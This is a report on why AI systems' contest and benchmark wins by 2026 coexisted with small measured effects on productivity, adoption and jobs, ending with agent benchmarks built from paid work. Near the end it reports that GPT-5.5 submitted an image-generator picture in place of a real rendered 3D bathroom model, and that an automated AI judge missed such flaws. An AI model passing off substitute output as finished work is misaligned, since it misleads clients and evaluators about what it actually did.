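# Why contest-level AI performance coexisted with little real-world automation

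## What had AI won by 2026, and what counts as automation?

Between 2024 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics contest for school students and outscored every human team in the leading programming contest for universities. In November 2026, one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsettled since 1859. Over the same years, output and employment across the economy changed little. Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between AI's results in contests and benchmarks and the share of real work it has taken over, and about how long the gap will last.

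### The contest record

Most of the systems in the table are language models, which are programs that developers first train to continue text and then train to reason through a problem before answering.

| Date | Contest or problem | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 of 42 points, silver-medal level |
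| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version (Google DeepMind) | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level |
| September 2025 | International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), World Finals | GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 problems |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics problems | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% |
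| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude (Anthropic), working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Proved, with a computer-checked proof |

The two Olympiad results came about under very different conditions. The contest sets six problems worth seven points each, and in 2024 gold began at 29 points, so Google DeepMind's score of 28 missed it by one point. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, and the systems then took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described a model that read the official problem text, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and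 finished within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers. Google's engineers had prepared the model with a collection of good solutions and some general hints for approaching Olympiad problems.

At the ICPC finals, university teams have five hours to write programs that solve a set of algorithmic problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the twelve, enough for second place against the 139 human teams. OpenAI's models solved all twelve, one more than the best human team. According to OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 answered eleven correctly, and an experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI's models could run and test their code but had no internet access, and The Decoder's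 *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* adds that an official judge evaluated their submissions alongside the students'.

The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days; Tier 4, the exceptionally difficult part, has 43 problems, two of them public. The score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which matters when interpreting the company's own score.

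Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found no errors, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year.

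Famous successes do not show how often the same systems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." To measure a success rate, they gave five AI systems the same 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, from a list that goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Solving two problems that no human had solved is striking, but a reader of the headlines might have guessed a much higher success rate.

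### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. By May 2026 this design had stopped working, because the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. The standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI lists scores for six recent models on the Diamond version, all between 92.6% and 96.0%.

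A model that only answers questions can do a limited range of work. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. The scaffold, called a "harness" in much of the literature, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

Scaffolds can change a score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that when the organisation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found a smaller effect in its October 2026 results, where GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven of ten problems correctly and ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on the same model, answered nine.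 A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together, and a person who types a question into a chat window may not be using the scaffold behind a published score.

### Tasks, jobs, automation and augmentation

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result. A job is a bundle of tasks, along with responsibility for how they turn out. Suppose a lawyer's client is about to sign a supply contract. Drafting a clause that caps the client's liability is a task, and a model can do it in seconds if it is given the parties, the sum and the governing law. The lawyer's job also includes finding out what the client is worried about, remembering that a manager promised the supplier something different in an email last spring, deciding which point to give up in the negotiation, and answering for the advice if it proves wrong. A model could also attempt some of these tasks, but somebody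 first has to notice that they need doing, because the lawyer isn't given a list of them.

Contests consist of tasks alone. The organisers have already chosen the problem, stated it in full and settled what counts as a solution.

Automation means that AI completes a piece of work to the required standard without a person doing or repairing it. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does, directs or checks the work. Which term applies depends on how much work is counted. If a model drafts a contract clause that needs no changes, AI has automated the drafting. If a lawyer then reads the clause against the rest of the contract before it goes out, AI has augmented the larger job of advising the client. A firm can automate many tasks without automating a single job, and claims about how much work AI "does" often confuse the two.

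The contest record contains both automation and augmentation. Gemini's 2025 Olympiad entry automated a task, since the system took the official problems and produced proofs that could be graded. The Riemann proof is an extreme case of augmentation. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, a report for the Associated Press, quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which also implies that the two had worked together for most of the project. Mathematicians still had work to do after the proof. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Golden that computer verification did not yet amount to understanding why the result is true. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the draft ran to 265 pages and still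 relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

### What the results seemed to promise

Some people in the industry had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outperform most people at most desk jobs, would soon lift economic growth to 20–30% a year or more, according to Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish*. World growth averaged 2.8% a year in the twentieth century. Production doubles every 25 years at that rate, but in less than four years at 20%.

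AI achieved these contest results, some of them years ahead of forecasts, but neither a surge in output nor the loss of a great many jobs came with them. A reader of the results might similarly have expected one or the other, reasoning that AI solves problems that defeat nearly every human being, that most desk work is easier than those problems, and that AI can therefore do most desk work and employers will use it for that.

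Contest wins support the forecast only with several further assumptions. The forecast concerned a system that outperforms most people at most desk jobs, which no Olympiad tests. One assumption is that work people find easier is also easier for a model, which is not always true. In spring 2026, Epoch AI staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave the best models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The models scored around 40% on the exercise, which took people well under half an hour in an informal trial. Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof also does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

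GPT-6 Astra's results fit the same pattern. OpenAI reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows from the software company Zapier. The two scores are not directly comparable, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard it is. Scores also depend on the implementation, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured 69% for the same model on its own version of AutomationBench. Still, the model was nearly perfect on research mathematics but not on routine office work. It also did not lead in software engineering, which is much closer to mathematics than most office work is. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that the model set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the corresponding index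 for software.

Even if the ability does carry over, the chain also assumes that doing the tasks adds up to doing the job, that the ability costs employers less than wages, and that they are willing and able to hand the work over. It further assumes that total output rises when some steps in production get faster, which need not happen if the other steps stay slow. Some people who take rapid AI progress seriously doubt this last assumption. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a recorded conversation, one participant is quite unsure that even a system as good as humans at everything and cheap to run would push yearly growth above 30%.

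### Three kinds of explanation

Each explanation for the gap implies that at least one of these premises is false. Depending on the explanation, the fault lies in the tests, the models, or the world around the models.

If the tests mislead, the models were never as close to doing ordinary work as their results suggested. The tests could mislead in three ways. Contest tasks may differ in kind from paid work because they are complete, self-contained and easy to grade. The scores may have been too high, for instance because models had seen the questions or their answers during training. Cost may also matter, since a result that takes a great deal of computing is weak evidence of what an employer can afford to run every day. Cost could also be grouped with the obstacles outside the models, because it depends on prices as well as on ability.

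The second kind of explanation is that the results are valid, but work demands something that contests do not. Models may fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate over many steps. They may also lack context, such as the client's history, the firm's habits, and the unwritten knowledge that people in a workplace use.

Other explanations are that the models can already do much of the work, but something outside them limits automation. Organisations may hold off on using AI that works because they have to fit it into old systems and someone must be liable for its mistakes. The remaining human work may be a bottleneck that limits total output however fast the other steps become. Users may also have failed to get the best out of the models because of poor instructions or a poor scaffold.

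More than one of these explanations can be true, and their importance can differ between a software company and a hospital. Trials on realistic work help separate them. If an agent fails at a firm's actual tasks even with a good scaffold and full access to the files, the problem is the model, and any benchmark that predicted success was misleading. If the agent succeeds but the firm still runs as before a year later, the obstacle is in the firm, its customers or the law.

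## How much work had AI taken over by late 2026?

No official statistic measures how much work AI does. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag (2026) wrote in June that researchers had only partial answers even to simpler questions, such as how many firms use AI and what they use it for. Economists instead look for signs of AI's effects in data on output, payrolls and company spending, and in surveys of managers. By late 2026 those signs were small almost everywhere except in software.

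### Output per hour

If AI were doing a large share of the work in an economy, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would be noticeably higher. In American business outside farming, it rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is unremarkable, because growth since 1947 has also averaged 2.1% a year, according to an August release (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The average fell to 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and has been 2.1% since then. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it is growth over a single quarter, expressed as a yearly rate, and single quarters vary a lot.

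Some economists credit AI with part of that recovery. Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the gains started to arrive in 2025, when productivity growth doubled (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His argument relies on the J-curve, the idea that firms adopting a major new technology first put effort into training and reorganisation, which lowers their measured productivity, and see the gains only later. Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's benefits were not yet visible in the national figures, but changed that assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

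In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that productivity growth had mostly picked up before generative AI spread. They judged AI's own effect on it to be small so far.

A stricter measure of productivity also shows far less growth. Firms can raise output per hour by buying more equipment or by working their existing staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity excludes growth from extra hours and equipment, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of using staff and machines more intensively. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this version grew just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity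 grew about 2.5%. Such adjustments are rough, and a result near zero can't rule out a small contribution from AI, though a large one would be hard to miss.

### The data-centre boom

Building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody does anything useful with them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That spending was still rising fast in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first official estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

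Data-centre investment raised GDP by much less than the amount spent. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imports explain most of the difference. When an American firm buys a server made abroad, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. The accompanying stock market boom has also encouraged spending, and together with the extra investment it raised GDP by about 0.6%.

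An earlier calculation by Furman suggested a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that growth in early 2025 would have almost vanished without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation subtracted the spending but left everything else unchanged, including the imports that the spending had paid for. The 2026 simulation lets the rest of the economy adjust, so it is a better guide to how much the boom mattered.

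Neither number includes gains from using AI, which Furman leaves out of the simulation. Furman sees a small increase beginning but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

### Wide but shallow adoption

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary too widely to show whether low adoption explains the small gains. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) compares the main ones. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. In a November 2025 survey of American executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the figure was about 78%. Part of the difference comes from how the surveys weight firms. The Census figure counts all firms equally, and it rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Executives also define use more broadly, and the Census results are sensitive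 to the wording of the question.

These rates don't measure how heavily firms use AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites research showing that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among typical US firms as "widespread but shallow". Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, by Kharazian and colleagues, groups firms by how much they spent on AI per employee in their first three months of use. The top third, classed as heavy users, spent only about $30 per employee a month. That sum rose later, but few employers would expect it to replace much labour.

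Records of what people ask AI to do measure the gap more directly. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), as summarised by Kharazian and colleagues, compared the tasks AI could in theory perform with the tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks, but only 33% showed meaningful use. The 33% figure still overstates automation, because it includes tasks in which a person checked or rewrote the result.

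*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to a US catalogue of occupational tasks. People used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. Some of the conversations were with models as old as GPT-3.5, so the share in late 2026 was probably higher. The paper also quotes an earlier estimate of 4%, based on Anthropic's usage data.

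### What executives report

The largest survey of AI's effects inside firms covered nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked them identical questions, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 90% of the managers estimated that it had not changed employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The consultancy Development Corporate, which reports these results, puts the average productivity gain at 0.29% over the three years.

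That works out to about a tenth of a percentage point a year. An effect that small would be undetectable in national statistics, where growth can change by whole percentage points from one quarter to the next. The executives' answers are also estimates, and a finance chief may not notice an analyst finishing a report an hour early. Executives who used AI themselves did so for only about an hour and a half a week, according to Fortune.

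The same executives expected more to come. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that those in the United States predicted AI would raise productivity by 2.25% over the next three years and reduce headcount by 1.2%. That productivity gain would be several times the gain so far, but less than one percentage point a year.

Other surveys show a similar pattern, with a minority doing well. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries for 2026. People Matters reports that 12% had seen both higher revenue and lower costs from AI, while 56% had seen neither. Reported benefits also varied with seniority. In a separate survey of 5,000 white-collar workers, 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers. Another 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time.

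### Jobs and entry-level hiring

Payroll records are better evidence than executives' impressions. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software development, accountancy and teaching. The study compared similar workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbots, before and after the tools arrived. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before agents could take on long tasks, so the study can't show what happened in 2026.

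American evidence on young workers looks worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whose results Kharazian and colleagues summarise, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that a language model could plausibly do. After the release of ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by roughly 16%. The researchers compared occupations within firms, which removes the effect of troubles that hit a whole company at once. But they didn't know which firms had adopted AI, so something else that affected the exposed occupations could have caused the fall.

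Kharazian and colleagues used records from Ramp, a company that processes card payments and bills for businesses, to see when each firm began paying for AI. They linked these payments to employment histories, which the data company Revelio Labs compiles from public online profiles, for 21,559 US firms between January 2021 and February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy users was 10.2% higher than in the comparison group, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The researchers detected no change in headcount among light users.

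This result doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Firms that adopted AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, and the gains were concentrated in information businesses. Comparing earlier adopters with later ones accounts for some of these differences, but a firm that has just raised money and plans to expand may buy AI and hire people for the same reason. Technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers.

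The two American studies could both be right. The payroll study follows occupations and the Ramp study follows firms, and a growing software company can hire more juniors while employers elsewhere hire fewer, perhaps because it is taking their business. Freelancers may also be losing work, which no headcount would show. Stevens (2026), another study that Kharazian and colleagues describe, found that firms which had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. They spent about three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers. This is better evidence of substitution than the headcount data, but it covers a small part of the labour market.

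A review of this literature published by Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. In another review, Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come.

### The exception: software

AI did much more of the work at the companies that build it than elsewhere. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and supervised work is still augmentation rather than automation.

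The code figure also doesn't measure the share of labour that AI has taken over. If engineers write as much code as before and a model adds nine times that amount, the model has written 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineers' typing. Customers pay for a program that does what they need, and a programmer can improve one by replacing a thousand tangled lines with a hundred clear ones. Somebody also has to choose what to build, review the changes and repair what breaks. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) quotes the workplace consultant Brian Elliott, who observes that AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

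*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several older trials that show how far activity and results can diverge. At Microsoft, developers with an AI assistant completed 13–22% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week. In a trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, largely because reviewing and fixing the model's code took more time than they had saved. The METR trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result can't be assumed to hold for the agents of late 2026, but it is still a reason not to judge productivity by the amount of code produced.

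Peck reports little doubt that software remains the strongest case of AI changing a line of work, but engineering headcount rose among Ramp's heavy users. Figures Peck takes from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, show that revenue per worker stayed flat at large American companies outside the technology giants.

### Could the gains exist without being measured?

If AI were doing much more than these figures suggest, GDP would still include the gains, though they would be hard to attribute to AI. When a firm sells more with the same staff, its sales enter GDP whatever the cause. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), by two researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that the US national accounts have no entry for AI and therefore estimates its effect indirectly. Its baseline model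 associates AI with higher productivity and, contrary to the payroll study, with a shift towards younger workers, though such results depend on the choice of model.

Free services are a better candidate for gains that GDP misses. GDP counts what people pay, so an answer from a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to households from internet access and online shopping, and AI may be repeating the pattern. Free AI services can even lower GDP. If someone writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, they get the same document, but measured output falls by $300. But if this were happening on a large scale, lawyers and others who sell such services would be losing customers and jobs, and the employment studies have found little of that so far.

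Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If customers are paying more for a better product but statisticians count the whole increase as inflation, measured real output will be too low.

Unreported use by workers is a weaker explanation. Somerstep and colleagues note that surveys of workers tend to under-report AI use, so adoption may well be higher than it appears. But if employees secretly use AI to get more done, the extra output still shows up in the firm's sales. If they use it to finish early and keep quiet, AI has done some of their work without raising output or changing the hours on payroll records. Nobody knows how common this is, and workers' own estimates are a poor guide. The METR developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them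 down. In another study that Lobentanzer reviews, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought an AI note-taker had cut their paperwork time, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured change.

A rough calculation limits how much growth the statistics could be missing. Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $34 trillion, so one percentage point of missing growth would mean about $340 billion of uncounted benefits, or $1,000 per American. That is conceivable, given that people use free assistants every day. If the economy had really grown by the 20% a year that some people in the industry had forecast, the statistics would be missing about $6 trillion in a single year, or nearly $18,000 per person.

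## How does paid work differ from contest tasks, and how do AI agents do at it?

AI may have had small economic effects because agents could not yet do most of the work that firms pay people for. Several research groups tested this by giving agents real commissions or close imitations of them. On the benchmark closest to real commissions, the best agent failed 97.5% of projects in October 2025 and 58.7% in November 2026.

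### What a contest leaves out

The written statement of a contest task contains everything a contestant needs. Someone can check the answer against a known solution, a set of tests or the rules of logic. The contestant has no client to question or please, and nothing that happened before the contest affects the answer. The task ends when the contestant submits an answer or runs out of time.

By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a commission in which a client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A reviewer can check the dimensions against the measurements, but the success of the bathroom design depends on whether the client likes it. The request is also incomplete, because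 a client who asks for several layouts expects to choose after seeing them and may not know beforehand what would make one better than another.

Such a job would normally lack the other contest features too. A designer would ask what the client can spend and whether the old bath has to stay. If the client had rejected an earlier proposal, the designer would need to know why. The job would end when the client stopped asking for changes, whether after one version or six.

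AI agents get a simpler version of this commission because it belongs to the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from past freelance projects, and a benchmark has to be the same for every agent. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report excluding projects that required interaction with people and having the original freelancers supply a sufficient brief and all the necessary files. The agent therefore gets a fairly complete statement of the task, has no client to consult, and submits its work once. The main remaining difference from a contest is that no program can reliably check the result.

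### Why checkable tasks are easier to train on

That difference affects training as well as testing. Developers improve the reasoning of language models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Every attempt needs a score, so the method works best where scoring is cheap, quick and hard to fool. A computer can compare a number with the known answer, run a program against tests, or check a Lean proof step by step.

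For the bathroom, the developer would need a person or a second model to review every attempt. People are too slow, since reviewing a million attempts at 20 minutes each would take about 170 people a full year. A second model is fast enough, but it has to be good at judging bathrooms. Contests therefore test models on the kind of task that developers can most easily train them to do, so a model's success in a contest is weaker evidence of its ability at other work than a person's success would be.

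Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. They add that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and that developers sometimes train a model for a particular test.

Earlier agent benchmarks also covered a narrow range of work. Mazeika and colleagues compared them with jobs posted on the freelance platform Upwork. The benchmarks concentrated on software engineering and on web-based research and writing, where models were already fairly strong. The freelance jobs were much more varied and included a lot of design, marketing, administration, and audio and video production.

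In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose benchmark subjects by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models bring high returns. Their benchmark covers eleven such areas, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That may be a good way to predict where AI will earn money first, but it is less useful for explaining why the economy as a whole changed so little. The best model scored 12% on the benchmark in November 2026, so even in these fields models could not do many of the tasks.

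### Three benchmarks built from paid work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three attempts to measure AI performance on paid digital work other than coding. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI developed GDPval, and Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals from the relevant fields, developed APEX-Agents. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives more recent scores for APEX-Agents.

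| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Average human time | Grading | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects, mostly with visual or audio output | 29 hours | People compare the agent's work with the professional's | 2.5% (October 2025); 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026); 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
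| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks that professionals wrote in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026); 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026, revised version) |

In one GDPval task, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment maker. It receives a customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and prepares a quotation as a spreadsheet. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent calculates what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth today if the company became a real-estate investment trust, a legal form with special tax rules. The company's documents are stored with files on unrelated companies and projects, so the agent first has to find the ones it needs.

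In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Longer tasks were not always harder, since GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents. The kind of output required probably matters more. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly involve text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index requires 3D models, videos and musical arrangements, which AI models were generally worse at producing. Mercor's reviewers also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made them differ from ordinary professional work.

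Each of these percentages describes one selection of tasks, not the share of all work that AI can do. In February, a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI matched or beat professionals on three tasks out of four, and from the Remote Labor Index that it could complete one project in 25. The Remote Labor Index has the advantage that most of its tasks are work a client had already paid for, rather than tasks its designers invented.

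### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

To build the index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 in all. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, some over 100 hours or $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

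The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Its designers left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that graders cannot easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. This last exclusion may make AI look worse than it would on remote work as a whole, because agents are best at programming.

Human evaluators look at the brief, the professional's files and the agent's files, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional. The designers first tried detailed checklists, but some work satisfied every item and still fell short of a professional standard, so they switched to an overall judgement. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. High agreement was easier to reach because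 nearly all the work failed in 2025, and two evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed completely.

The two organisations behind the index ran the agents for the first results, in October 2025, and trained evaluators graded the work by hand. The best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.2%. For the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety tested three newer models, and Scale's research arm again graded the work by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 when the results came out. The July agents also had better scaffolds and more computing time than those of October 2025, so better models explain only part of the rise.

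Some of the July failures look quite good at first sight. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a long stone with pointed ends. Fable 5's ring was far better than anything earlier models had made, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of three sample projects by Fable 5 (the ring, the bathroom commission and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company) would pass as finished work.

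The largest jump came in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The earlier scores came from the index's developers and these came from a company that makes some of the models tested, so the two sets are comparable only if the November graders were as strict. If they were, the best agent's completion rate rose from roughly one project in six to two in five within about four months.

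Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the index as Opus 5.5. But *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the new model was not appreciably better for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage lay in difficult, complex or long tasks. People who judge AI by its help with emails and recipes could therefore easily miss a change in how many whole projects it can complete.

### Why an automated judge overrated the new models

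Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that inspected the professional's files and the other agent's files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted only the acceptance threshold, until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four older systems, as human evaluators had. They then used it on two models whose work it had not judged before.

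The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25% that people had passed. For Opus 4.8 it passed 18.8% against 8.3%, or 2.3 times as many. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking which model is ahead, but it would have greatly overstated how much work AI could do.

GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign shows how this can happen. The brief required pictures of the redesigned room, which a professional makes by building a 3D model and using software to render pictures from it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures, and the good-looking picture submitted with it was made with an image generator. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around inside it. AI agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an AI judge tends to miss flaws in the same kind of work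 that AI workers do badly.

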